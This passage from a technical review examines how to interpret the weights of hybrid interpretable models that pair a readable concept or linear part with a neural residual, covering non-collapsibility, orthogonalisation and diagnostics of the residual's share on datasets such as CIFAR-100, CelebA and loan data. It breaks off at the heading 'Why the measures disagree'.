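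The simulations favour the method because the simulated outcomes depended on the cleaned embeddings. In the worked example, removing c from z leaves z − 0.5c, and a regression on c and this cleaned feature gives c a weight of 3.5, which is 1.5 too high. Since the cleaned feature is uncorrelated with c, adjusting for it linearly cannot change c's weight. Feldman and colleagues' theory allows for this failure. It bounds the bias by 2Lδ, where L is the outcome's sensitivity to other features and δ is how far those features still differ between the groups after adjustment. For two groups one unit apart in c, L is 3 and δ is 0.5, so the bound is 3, and the actual bias of 1.5 falls within it. The method gives a good estimate only if δ is small, and removing c from the controls does not make it small.

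### If people label the concepts

If c is an expert's own label rather than a function of h, two images with nearly the same embedding can receive different labels, so c may still vary once h is known. Robinson's condition can then hold, and when it does, c has a well-defined weight at a fixed embedding.

The meaning of a concept's weight at fixed embedding h depends on why the concept's labels vary. If the expert notices a faint veil that the network has missed, and such veils affect the outcome, the weight measures the value of that extra detail. If the labels vary only because of careless mistakes, the weight is zero even when the concept itself matters greatly, because h already contains the true concept and the mistakes don't help predict the outcome. If the expert has also read the patient's notes, the weight may reflect information from them.

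Estimates will also be imprecise when h predicts the label c well. Other things equal, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the share of c's variance that h leaves unexplained. If h explains 95% of that variance, a researcher needs 20 times as many images for the same precision as with a label h can't predict at all, and 100 times as many if h explains 99%.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) separates this practical difficulty from a failure of identification. In its simulation, a single hidden variable affected who received a treatment. Treated and untreated cases overlapped well on that variable, but much less in the high-dimensional data that stood in for it. The effect remained identifiable, but estimates based on the full data became unstable. A smaller set of controls may therefore help when the concepts are labeled by humans, but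 when concept scores are computed from h, shrinking the set changes the quantity being estimated.

Even a well-estimated weight for human labels does not carry over directly to the deployed model. At test time, a post-hoc bottleneck receives scores computed from the embedding, so the scores cannot vary if the embedding is fixed.

### Weights in classifiers

In the linear example, adding z would leave the weight on c unchanged if the two were uncorrelated. In logistic regression, the weights can change even when the added predictor is independent of the existing ones, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility.

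*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical trial of 40 patients in two groups. The odds ratio compares the odds of death with and without the intervention, and the logistic weight is the logarithm of this ratio.

| Patients | Intervention: dead, alive | Control: dead, alive | Odds ratio | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
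| Group A | 9, 1 | 5, 5 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Group B | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Both | 14, 6 | 6, 14 | 5.4 | 1.69 |

Half of each group received the intervention, so group membership doesn't confound the comparison. The intervention raised the risk of death by 40 percentage points in group A, in group B and overall. In group A the risk rose from 50% to 90%, and in the combined data from 30% to 70%. The increase in the combined data is smaller on the logit scale, because that scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%.

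The gap widens as the missing predictor becomes more important. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the true weight is 1, and an unrelated yes-or-no variable shifts the logit by 2. Leaving out that variable lowers the weight to 0.79, or to 0.43 if the shift is 4. *Making apples from oranges* describes a model with an odds ratio of 10 and an independent variable that adds anything from −10 to 10 to the logit. Averaging over that variable reduces the odds ratio to about 1.6. More data would not close the gap, because it is not a sampling error.

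Mood concludes in *Logistic Regression* that researchers cannot straightforwardly compare logistic weights across samples, or across models with different predictors. In *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, Pearce (2026) treats the basic result as well established. In a concept model, the weight on veils may therefore rise when a developer adds an unrelated concept, even though what veils indicate has not changed.

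Non-collapsibility also affects the residual. In the example where the true weight is 1 and the concept model alone learns 0.79, an r with access to the concept must add 0.21c, along with the missing variable's contribution, to match the true probabilities. So in a classifier, r supplies part of the concept's contribution even when the concept is measured perfectly, g has no penalty, and the missing variable is unrelated to the concept. In linear regression, r would have nothing to add for c under these conditions.

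Sources disagree about how serious this problem is. *Regression and Causality* (2020) warns that a logistic weight can have a different sign from the overall association. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) states that non-collapsibility pulls the overall odds ratio toward 1 but never past it. The second claim is correct for non-collapsibility alone. If a concept raises the risk by the same odds ratio in every group, and the groups are balanced, it must also raise the risk overall. A reversed sign needs another cause, such as confounding or an effect that differs between groups. According to *Rothman diagrams*, differing effects are a much more serious problem than non-collapsibility for researchers who look for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes.

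### Weights and causes

So far, "effect" has meant a difference between inputs, with or without something held fixed. A causal effect is the change that would follow if someone altered c. The rule y = 2c + 3z, read as a regression, fits several causal stories:

| Causal story | Change in y if someone raises c by one unit |
|---|---|
| z influences c, and both influence y | 2 |
| c influences z, and both influence y | 3.5 |
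| y influences c and z, which do not influence y | 0 |

All three can produce the same data, so no method of fitting g and r can distinguish them. The last is the most plausible for skin lesions. A blue-whitish veil is a sign of melanoma, and removing the colour would not make a malignant lesion benign. So the weight on a veil can be useful for diagnosis without being a causal effect in this sense. Likewise, a concept model may give "dining table" a positive weight for recognising wine glasses because the two often appear together in its training photos.

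A separate causal question is how the model's prediction changes if someone edits the photograph to add a veil. For the hybrid 2c + 3z, the prediction changes by 2 for each unit the edit adds to c, plus 3 times any change in z. If a user instead overwrites the concept score by hand and leaves the photograph alone, r does not change, and the prediction changes by 3.5 for each unit of c.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that once the residual is added, "the net effect of concepts may be different". They also caution that the weights may not reflect causal effects. They write that estimating those effects would require careful treatment of issues such as interactions between concepts, which they leave to future work.

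## How can the split between the two parts be made unique?

PCBM-h fits the interpretable part g alone and then freezes it, which gives g definite weights. Joint fitting instead trains g and the residual part r together on one loss. If both parts receive the same inputs in joint fitting, the data do not determine the weights of g, even when the inputs are ordinary measurements rather than scores computed from an embedding.

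Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, describe the problem for a linear model and a neural network that share a feature x. The network can also learn linear functions, so any multiple of x can move from one part to the other without changing the predictions, just as a multiple of a concept score can move between g and r. Suppose x takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the best predictions are 4x + 2x². One training run may end with a linear weight of 1 and a network that computes 3x + 2x², and another with a linear weight of 6 and a network that computes −2x + 2x². The two models make the same predictions, but a reader would draw different conclusions from their weights.

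### Projection during training

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein prevent this by removing from the network everything linear in the shared inputs. They call the combined model semi-structured because only one part has a fixed, readable form.

The last layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers produced. Let X be a matrix with one row per observation and one column per interpretable input, and let U hold the network's last-layer features for the same observations. The matrix

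P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

projects onto the span of the interpretable inputs. PU is the part of the features that linear functions of those inputs can reproduce, and U − PU is the part they can't. The model becomes

prediction = Xw + (U − PU)γ

where γ holds the last layer's weights. In the example, a network that computes 3x + 2x² has outputs of −1, 0 and 5. Regressing these on x gives a weight of (1 + 0 + 5) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 3. Subtracting 3x leaves 2, 0 and 2, which is 2x². Since the network can no longer supply any multiple of x, the linear part has to supply all of it, and its weight must be 4.

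The split is now unique. If two splits gave the same predictions, the difference between their linear parts would cancel the difference between their network parts. But the linear difference lies in the span of X and the network difference is orthogonal to that span, so both must be zero. The weights in the linear part are also unique if no input is a linear combination of the others.

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) describe *deepregression*, an R package that inserts the projection automatically whenever the network and the readable part share inputs.

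### What goes wrong in small batches

In principle, the projection does not reduce accuracy. Rügamer proved in 2023 that the constrained model can represent the same predictions as the unconstrained one, as long as there are more observations than interpretable inputs. But networks usually learn from small batches of data, and the method computes a new projection for each batch.

If the independent inputs outnumber the observations in a batch, a linear function can reproduce any set of values on that batch, so the projection removes the network's entire contribution. A model with the 170 concepts of the CIFAR-100 experiment, trained on batches of 128 images, would in effect have no residual, regardless of the size of the full training set. The same happens on a full dataset with fewer observations than independent inputs. Rügamer and colleagues regard that case as a property of the method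 more than a limitation, since excluding the network is then the only way to identify the readable effects.

Predictions also depend on which observations share a batch. Suppose training has succeeded, so the linear part is 4x and the network computes 2x². If a batch contains x = 1 and x = −1, the network outputs 2 for both. These outputs have no linear component, so the projection leaves them unchanged and the prediction for x = 1 is 4 + 2 = 6. If the batch instead contains x = 1 and x = 0, the outputs are 2 and 0. The function 2x fits these exactly, so the projection removes them and the prediction for x = 1 is 4.

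Rügamer shows that the variance of this extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size. Switching off the projection at prediction time avoids the error if the network has already learned features orthogonal to the inputs, but it doesn't help if small batches prevented the network from learning. In simulations, the projection also slowed training, and the number of extra iterations grew roughly in line with the number of interpretable inputs.

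### Orthogonalisation after training

Rügamer's alternative, post-hoc orthogonalisation, leaves training alone and changes only how the finished model divides its prediction:

1. Train g and r jointly, with no constraint on either.
2. Compute r for every training observation, and regress it on the interpretable inputs by least squares. Call the resulting weights α.
3. Add α to the weights of g.
4. Subtract Xα from r.

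The predictions do not change, because the last two steps add and subtract the same quantity:

Xw + r = X(w + α) + (r − Xα)

In the example, the first training run has w = 1 and α = 3, and the second has w = 6 and α = −2. Both end with a weight of 4 and a network part of 2x². For a new observation, the model subtracts the linear function it learned from the training data, so other observations in the batch don't affect the result.

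The regression can cover a dataset of any size because it needs only XᵀX and Xᵀr. Both are sums over observations, so a computer can add them up batch by batch and get the same α as it would from processing the full dataset at once.

A little algebra shows what the new weights mean:

w + α = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xw + r)

These are the weights from regressing the model's whole prediction on the interpretable inputs. If the joint fit minimises squared loss without penalties, the model's errors are uncorrelated with those inputs, so regressing the labels on them would give the same weights. Orthogonalisation therefore gives the same linear model as the first step of sequential fitting. In the previous section's worked example, the weight is 3.5, the best weight for predicting from the concept alone, rather than 2, the concept's effect with the missing feature held fixed.

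A developer could apply the same steps to a finished PCBM-h and move back into g whatever its elastic-net penalty had pushed into r. But least squares would give almost every concept a nonzero weight, so g would no longer be sparse. Projecting only onto the concepts that g already uses would keep it sparse, but would leave the linear effects of all the other concepts in r. After either projection, deleting r would no longer be enough to restore the original bottleneck, and the developer would also need g's old weights.

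### Simulations and benchmarks from 2023

Rügamer tested whether the methods recover known weights in simulated data with 1, 3 or 10 linear effects and either 100 or 1,000 observations. The true weights were spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. Without orthogonalisation, the root mean square error of the estimated weights was above 1.5, about the average size of the true weights, in most settings. Both forms of orthogonalisation generally gave estimates close to the true values, although projection during training sometimes had larger errors.

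This was a favourable test because the features were standard normal draws, apparently independent of one another. When features are independent, the weight from fitting an input alone equals its effect with the others held fixed. The simulation shows that orthogonalisation removes the arbitrariness of joint fitting, but it provides little evidence about correlated inputs.

A benchmark on six small tabular datasets compared the prediction errors from projection during training and orthogonalisation afterwards. On Airfoil (1,503 observations), the mean squared error was 113 with projection and 14 with orthogonalisation. An additive model with no network scored 119, so under projection the network added almost nothing to the readable part of the hybrid. On the other five datasets, orthogonalisation either matched projection or had a lower error, by up to about a factor of two.

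A plain network with one layer of 200 units scored 22 on Airfoil, which might suggest that the readable part improved the predictions. The full results show that this depended on the network:

| Hidden layers | Hybrid, orthogonalised afterwards | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 14 | 22 |
| 200 and 200 units | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 units | 9.5 | 23 |
| 20 and 20 units | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The readable part helped networks with one hidden layer but made no real difference to those with two. Orthogonalisation did not affect any of these scores, because it leaves the predictions of the jointly trained hybrid unchanged.

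Rügamer also applied the method to a dataset of about 120 million US flights, fitting curves for the effects of year, month, distance and scheduled times on delays. Orthogonalisation changed most of the curves only slightly, but those for scheduled departure and arrival times became noticeably larger and more varied, because the network had learned part of those effects. A reader of the original model would have underestimated how much delays depend on the time of day.

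### A correction for penalised curves

Readable models often use smoothing splines. Ordinary least squares ignores their penalty on roughness, so the regression in step 2 can transfer wiggles that the penalised spline would never have fitted. Rügamer calls this over-orthogonalisation. The correction uses the spline's own penalty when computing α:

α = (XᵀX + λK)⁻¹Xᵀr

Here K is a matrix that measures roughness and λ is the strength of the penalty. In some simulations with curved effects, a version that chose λ from the data recovered the true curves better than plain orthogonalisation did.

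The correction weakens the guarantee of uniqueness. The earlier single-feature example shows this, with a simple penalty on the size of the feature's weight and λ = 1. If training stops at x plus a network of 3x + 2x², the transferred weight is 6 / (2 + 1) = 2, and the final weight is 3. If training stops at zero plus a network of 4x + 2x², the transferred weight is 8 / 3, and the final weight is 2.67. Both models make the same predictions, but the final weight depends on where training stopped. Applying the penalised regression to the whole prediction, rather than only to r, would give 2.67 in both cases.

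### Separate inputs

Another way to obtain a unique split is to keep the readable variables out of the network altogether. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, use this rule in models of how people choose between options such as a car and a train. Each option has a score, called its utility, to which price and travel time contribute linearly. A network adds a contribution from other variables. If t is a readable variable, the rule requires that

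∂r/∂t = 0

so the weight on t describes the whole direct effect of t on the score.

The true formula in their simulation had three linear effects and one interaction between two other variables. They fitted each model to 1,000 simulated people and repeated this 100 times.

| Model | Average error, first weight | Average error, second weight | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 6.4% | 14.4% | 77% |
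| Linear model without the interaction | 26.7% | 26.7% | 66% |
| Linear model + network, shared inputs | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Linear model + network, separate inputs | 7.1% | 15.2% | 76% |

The two hybrids predicted almost equally well, but sharing the inputs made the weights far worse than those of the plain linear model.

Separating the inputs does not make them independent. Sifringer and colleagues replaced one of the network's inputs with a variable correlated with a readable one. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the estimates were nearly as good as those from the true formula. Above 0.8, they were no longer reliably better than those of a misspecified linear model.

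The choice of rule can affect practical conclusions. In models fitted to a Swiss survey of 9,036 travel choices, the value of a minute saved is the time weight divided by the cost weight. This comes to 1.93 francs in the standard linear model and 1.06 francs in a hybrid with only time, cost and frequency in the readable part and everything else in the network. (The paper's table lists the inverse ratios, 0.52 and 0.94.) The true value is unknown, but the hybrid predicted held-out choices much better than the linear model.

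A concept model cannot satisfy the rule just by withholding the concept scores from the network r, because r can compute them from the embedding. The rule is better suited to readable inputs that come from another source, such as blood tests used alongside an x-ray.

### The smallest correction that fits

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, choose the split in which the network does as little as possible. They study systems that change over time according to an unknown law F, when a scientist knows only part of the equation. The model is

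F = F_p + F_a

where F_p is a physical equation with unknown parameters and F_a is a neural network. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observed motion, the method looks for the one with the smallest F_a. In practice, training minimises the size of F_a plus a weighted prediction error, and keeps increasing the weight on the error so that the final model fits closely.

Yin and colleagues prove that the split is unique if every law has exactly one nearest member in the family of physical equations. Under squared distance, this holds for any closed convex family. The physical part is then the member nearest to the true law. If the family is linear, this member is an orthogonal projection of the true law, so the rule gives the same split as post-hoc orthogonalisation. In the earlier example, a linear part kx leaves a remainder of 4x + 2x² − kx, whose sum of squares is smallest at k = 4.

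The experiments used simulated systems with known parameters:

| System | Missing from the equation | Parameter error, physics alone | Parameter error, with the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion of two substances | reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Waves | damping | 10.4% | 0.31% |
| Pendulum | friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

Joint fitting without the rule gave an error of 6.4% on the first system, so most of the improvement there came from adding a network. The rule removed much of the remaining error.

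However, the nearest equation may not be the true one. The pendulum is a favourable case because the force from gravity depends on its angle and friction depends on its speed. It moves fastest at the bottom of its swing, where the angle is zero, so the two forces are nearly uncorrelated and the missing friction hardly shifts the estimate for gravity. In O'Hagan's machine, losses and the simulator's output both grow with effort, so the smallest correction gives the best-fitting efficiency rather than the true one.

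### Partialling out in earth science

Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, study a model of the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem releases. Its sensitivity to temperature is a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which this release, or respiration, rises when the air warms by 10 °C:

respiration = base rate × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

A neural network learns the base rate from weather data. If temperature is among its inputs, the network can multiply the base rate by c^((T − T_ref)/10) while Q₁₀ falls to Q₁₀/c, and the predictions stay the same. Earth scientists call this equifinality. For instance, at 10 °C above the reference temperature, a base rate of 1 with Q₁₀ = 1.5 gives the same respiration as a base rate of 0.75 with Q₁₀ = 2.

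Cohrs and colleagues remove the ambiguity by leaving temperature out of the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(respiration) = log(base rate) + log(Q₁₀) × (T − T_ref)/10

This is a partially linear model, so double machine learning can estimate log(Q₁₀) by partialling the other weather variables out of both temperature and respiration. On synthetic data with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, Cohrs and colleagues report that this gives more reliable estimates than training the whole model together, especially with little data or strong regularisation.

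They also describe an optional last step, similar to PCBM-h, that fixes the estimated coefficient and trains a new network on what remains. This network may take temperature as an input. The estimate of Q₁₀ stays the same, but the hybrid's predicted response to warming also includes whatever the network adds.

The method assumes that the equation correctly excludes temperature from the base rate. It also requires Robinson's condition, which temperature can meet but concept scores computed from an embedding cannot.

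### Limiting how steeply the network can change

Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, restrict the network without forbidding linear effects. Their model adjusts each input before applying its weight:

score = b + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + νᵢ(x))

The network ν has a limited Lipschitz constant L, so its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. If L is below 1, each adjusted input xᵢ + νᵢ(x) rises when xᵢ rises. With one input and L = 0.5, the slope of the score stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times the displayed weight.

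The limit rules out some splits but still allows more than one. A slope of 3 could come from a weight of 3 with no adjustment, a weight of 2.5 with ν = 0.2x, or a weight of 4 with ν = −0.25x. Splittgerber and colleagues therefore add a version of post-hoc orthogonalisation. On car fuel consumption data, they compared the 20 best-performing model settings for each split of the data. The weights varied much less between these settings with orthogonalisation, which is evidence that it helps on real data as well as in simulations.

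### A unique weight can describe very little

Orthogonalisation removes everything linear from r, but r can still account for most of the prediction. If the model in the first example predicted 4x + 200x², its unique weight would still be 4, although nearly all of the variation comes from the squared term. A prediction of 200x² alone would have a weight of zero, even though it depends only on x.

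The weight is also unique only for a given set of observations. If x took the values 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1, post-hoc orthogonalisation of the same function, 4x + 2x², would give a weight of 7.6.

Splittgerber and colleagues measure how well each weight still describes its input by dividing the variance of xᵢ by the variance of xᵢ + νᵢ(x). A value of 1 means the network made no adjustment. On the car data, the values ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, so a reader could interpret the weights much as in an ordinary linear model. Predicting strokes from patient records needed a much looser limit, with L close to 14. In that model, the value for the heart disease input was 0.54, so almost half of the variation in the adjusted input came from the network.

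Even a value of 1 can be misleading. In the stroke model, body mass index had a value of 1.00, but its effect on the prediction was clearly curved. The network had used body mass index to adjust other inputs, including heart disease and high blood pressure, while leaving body mass index itself unchanged.

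## How can the residual's share be measured and limited?

Since r can supply most of the prediction even after orthogonalisation, anyone reading g's weights needs to know how much of the model those weights describe. Researchers have measured this by comparing how much of the outcome g and r each explain, comparing how much each varies, and switching r off to see which predictions change. Some have also trained models to rely less on r.

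### The share of explained variance

PIE, the tabular model of Wang and colleagues, adds boosted trees r to a sum of curves g. It trains both parts on one objective:

average loss of [g(x) + r(x)] + λ₁J₁(g) + λ₂J₂(r)

Each feature's curve has its own vector of coefficients. J₁ adds up the lengths of these vectors, so a large λ₁ removes whole features from g. J₂ counts the leaves of the trees and adds the square of each leaf's output, so a large λ₂ leaves fewer and weaker trees. An infinite λ₂ leaves only the curves, and an infinite λ₁ leaves only the trees. Cross-validation picks the pair of values that predicts best.

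Wang and colleagues measure the share of g with the ratio

π = R²(g) / R²(g + r)

where R² is the fraction of the outcome's variance that a prediction explains. They report accuracy as relative error, which is 1 − R², so a model that always predicts the average scores 1 and a perfect model scores 0. These are their results on five of eight datasets:

| Dataset | Error, additive model alone | Error, PIE | Error, g taken out of PIE | π |
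|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.076 | 0.002 | 0.107 | 0.895 |
| Power grid | 0.217 | 0.045 | 0.218 | 0.822 |
| Protein structure | 0.681 | 0.359 | 0.691 | 0.482 |
| Crime | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.778 | 0.235 |
| Energy use | 0.833 | 0.448 | 0.891 | 0.196 |

On the energy data, PIE cut the relative error from 0.833 to 0.448, close to the 0.420 of boosted trees with no readable part. But the curves explained only 11% of the variance (1 − 0.891), while the whole model explained 55%. The ratio of curves to whole model is about 0.2, so most of PIE's predictive power came from the trees.

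The crime data show that a low ratio does not always mean the readable model is inadequate. An additive model alone explained 91% of the variance and PIE explained 92%, so adding the trees improved the fit very little. Yet the g inside PIE explained only 22%, because joint fitting had let the trees explain variance that the curves could have explained. The exact ratio is unreliable because it varied widely between test folds, with a standard deviation of 0.238.

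Sequential fitting avoids this problem. Fitting g to the outcome first, without r, gives it the smallest error its form allows, apart from the effects of penalties and sampling, so it has the highest π for a given total accuracy. If r then brought the model to the same accuracy as PIE, π would be 0.98 on the crime data and 0.30 on the energy data. The energy figure is still low because the additive model explains so little of the variation in energy use.

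### Limiting the trees by loosening the curves

On the Parkinson's data, Wang and colleagues found that π responded more to λ₁, the penalty on the curves, than to λ₂, the penalty on the trees, even though increasing λ₂ is the more obvious way to raise π. Lowering λ₁ let the curves explain more, which left less for the trees. Changing λ₂ mainly affected the error.

The reverse happened when they limited g to at most eight features. On the power grid data, π fell from 0.822 to 0.331 while the error stayed at 0.045. On the energy data, π fell from 0.196 to 0.058 and the error rose only from 0.448 to 0.451. The trees replaced almost everything the curves had lost, so the change could not be detected from the accuracy.

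The elastic-net penalty in PCBM-h can move part of the prediction into r in the same way.

### What readers thought of a black-box share

Wang and colleagues also asked 57 people, mostly students in computing, statistics and business, to rate how easy three models were to understand and explain. Everyone saw a linear model with seven features and a PIE model with six features plus a black-box term that made up 10% of the predicted value. The third model was randomly chosen to be either a PIE model with a 40% black-box term or a linear model with 14 features.

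Participants found the PIE model with the 10% term almost as easy as the seven-feature linear model, and easier than the one with 14 features. They gave lower ratings at 40%, complaining that an unknown combination of features accounted for too much of the prediction. The differences were small overall.

The study measured how easy people thought the models were, not whether they could use them correctly. Its percentages are also shares of the predicted value, which includes any constant, so they differ from π. Suppose every prediction starts at 90, g adds or subtracts 1, and r adds or subtracts 10. Then r is never more than about an eighth of the predicted value, but it supplies 99% of the variation between cases. A reader who sees only r's share of the predicted value might accept the model because the black-box term looks small.

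### Switching off the side channel

R² suits numerical outcomes, but most concept models predict classes. Debot and Marra propose a measure for any model with a side channel, a path to the prediction that bypasses the concepts. In PCBM-h, the side channel is r.

Their method runs the model twice on each input. The first run is the normal one. The second replaces the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of inputs that get the same class both times:

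SIS = P(class with the side channel = class with the fixed value)

A score of 1 means that the side channel never changes the predicted class. In the earlier skin lesion example, g contributed 1.1 to the logit and r contributed −1.6. If r averages zero over the training images, the model predicts malignant with r fixed at its average and benign with the actual r, so this example lowers the score.

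Published accuracies set an upper limit on this kind of agreement. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of PCBM-h was 0.520 without r and 0.680 with it. Two classifiers that agree on an image are either both right or both wrong, so the difference in accuracy must come from images where they disagree. The residual therefore changed the predicted class of at least 16% of the images.

An agreement score should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two unrelated classifiers each label 95% of cases as benign, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of cases. Chance agreement is an especially severe problem in MNIST-Addition, where the model gives a yes-or-no answer for each possible sum of two digits and nearly all the correct answers are "no". For that task, Debot and Marra use stricter versions of accuracy and SIS that compare the full set of answers for each input.

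### How precise is the score?

A test set gives only an estimate of SIS. To say how far it may be from the true value, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of n independent values between 0 and 1:

P(|estimate − true value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin for 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 1,000 test inputs, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is √(3.69 / 2,000), or 0.043, so an estimate of 60% has an interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra report 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it covers every possible true value, but the usual normal approximation still gives a margin of three points.

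### Training the model to agree with itself

Debot and Marra turn the same comparison into a penalty. A count of agreements has no useful slope for training, so they compare the predicted probabilities instead. The loss becomes

task loss + α × concept loss + β × average distance between the two predictions

where the distance can be, for example, the total variation distance. With two classes, this is the difference between the two probabilities of the same class. For the skin lesion, the normal prediction is a 38% chance of malignancy and the prediction with r fixed is 75%, so the distance is 0.37. If the lesion is benign, r lowers its cross-entropy loss from 1.39 to 0.47. A saving of 0.91 is worth a penalty of 0.37β as long as β is below about 2.4. Above that, the training loss for this lesion would be lower without r's contribution.

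During joint training, the model can reduce the penalty by using r less or by making better use of the concepts. In PCBM-h's second fit, g is frozen, so the same penalty could only change r, which would pull the hybrid toward the original bottleneck.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of concept model on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. When they trained the models only for accuracy, the scores were low on both datasets. Low scores could be reasonable on CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient for the task. The concepts are sufficient in MNIST-Addition, and some of the models used a neural network that could learn to add the digits, but those models still relied heavily on the side channel. It carried information from the same images, and the loss did not favour the concepts over it.

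With the penalty, neural predictors stayed accurate on MNIST-Addition, but linear ones did not. A model based on logical rules should also have stayed accurate, but it failed to learn suitable rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, the model became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of the side channel. The penalty can therefore show that a model's readable part is weak, but training with it doesn't always fix that weakness.

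On CelebA, the penalty could reduce accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for predicting whether a face was young belonged to unnamed features from the side channel when the model was trained without the penalty, but the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair when the penalty was added.

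Two other training methods raised SIS less on CelebA. One switched the side channel off at random during training, which helped only as long as accuracy didn't drop. The other gave the concept part its own loss, much as sequential fitting does, and raised SIS only slightly. Even when g is fitted to the labels first, r can still change many predictions.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the penalty, because models trained with it learned the fixed value that replaces the side channel, while the others generally used an average. An average embedding may not resemble any real embedding, and it can make a neural predictor's output unpredictable. Some of the disagreement in the models without the penalty may therefore come from the replacement value. This matters less for an additive model, where the average only shifts every logit by the same amount.

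### Three diagnostics for credit scores

*FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) uses a semi-structured model, findr, to predict whether a borrower will default on a loan. The model adds a linear logit g to a neural network r, whose features are orthogonalised against the inputs of g. The training loss includes a fairness penalty on differences between the scores of younger and older borrowers, but no penalty on the size of r. Three diagnostics measure how large r has become.

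The explained variability ratio is g's share of the variation in the logit:

Var(g) / Var(g + r)

Orthogonalisation makes g and r uncorrelated, so the denominator equals Var(g) + Var(r) and the ratio lies between 0 and 1.

The decision disagreement rate is the share of borrowers whom g alone would classify differently from the full model:

P(g and g + r are on opposite sides of 0)

A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of default.

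The counterfactual sign error rate tests the direction of each weight. If the weight on debt is positive, the test raises every borrower's debt by a fixed amount and counts how often the full logit falls. If the weight is negative, the test lowers the feature instead. For feature j, the rate is

P(full logit falls when feature j moves in the direction that raises g)

Medina-Olivares and colleagues' published formula changes the feature in g but holds the network's inputs fixed, which should make the rate zero. They report nonzero rates, so they presumably changed the feature in both g and the network's inputs.

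They first simulated 10,000 borrowers with six features. When the true logit was linear, g's share of the variance was between 0.984 and 1.000, and r changed at most 0.2% of decisions. When the true logit also contained curves and interactions, the results depended on the weight of the fairness penalty:

| Fairness weight | g's share of variance | Decisions changed by r | Highest sign error rate |
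|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 12.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.436 | 11.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 0.469 | 6.8% | 42.4% |

The first two diagnostics worked as intended, since the share was close to 1 only when a linear model was correct. But from the first row to the last, the number of decisions changed by r fell by about half, while the most misleading weight became far more misleading. The fairness penalty affected the weight of one feature especially strongly, and that feature's values differed between the two groups. If the penalty pushed that weight close to zero, even a gentle slope in r could reverse the weight's sign.

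### Results on eight loan datasets

Medina-Olivares and colleagues then fitted findr to eight public datasets. The results below are averages over ten training runs without the fairness penalty, measured on test borrowers.

| Dataset | Default rate | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, findr | g's share of variance | Decisions changed by r | Highest sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 26.4% | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
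| South German | 30.0% | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.957 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 26.1% | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.946 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| MyHome | 40.0% | 0.615 | 0.616 | 0.935 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle Loan | 21.7% | 0.631 | 0.641 | 0.805 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| UK Credit | 4.0% | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Taiwan | 22.1% | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.527 | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.399 | 3.4% | 21.5% |

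All three diagnostics suggest that the weights describe the model well for MyHome but not for Taiwan. At least one of the Taiwan weights had the wrong sign for almost half of the borrowers, so a lender who used it to explain how someone could lower their risk would often give bad advice.

UK Credit is harder to judge. The network supplied a quarter of the variation in the logit, and one weight had the wrong sign for 43% of borrowers, but r changed essentially no decisions. Only 4% of these borrowers defaulted, so few are likely to have had a predicted risk above 50%, and both g and the full model would classify nearly everyone as safe at that threshold. A lender that rejects applicants above a 5% risk could see many disagreements, such as when g predicts a 3% risk and the full model predicts 10%.

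The low rate for Give Me Some Credit needs similar care in interpretation. The network changed 3.4% of decisions, which is about 1,000 of the 30,000 test borrowers, or half the number who defaulted. It also raised the AUC from 0.669 to 0.850, so it greatly changed how the model ranked borrowers by risk.

The highest sign error rate can exaggerate a problem because it covers only the worst feature. In South German, it was 15.8% even though g supplied 96% of the variation. The test set had only about 200 borrowers, and the rate varied considerably between training runs. A high rate is also less serious if the feature's weight is close to zero, because the feature then has little effect on average.

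### Why the measures disagree

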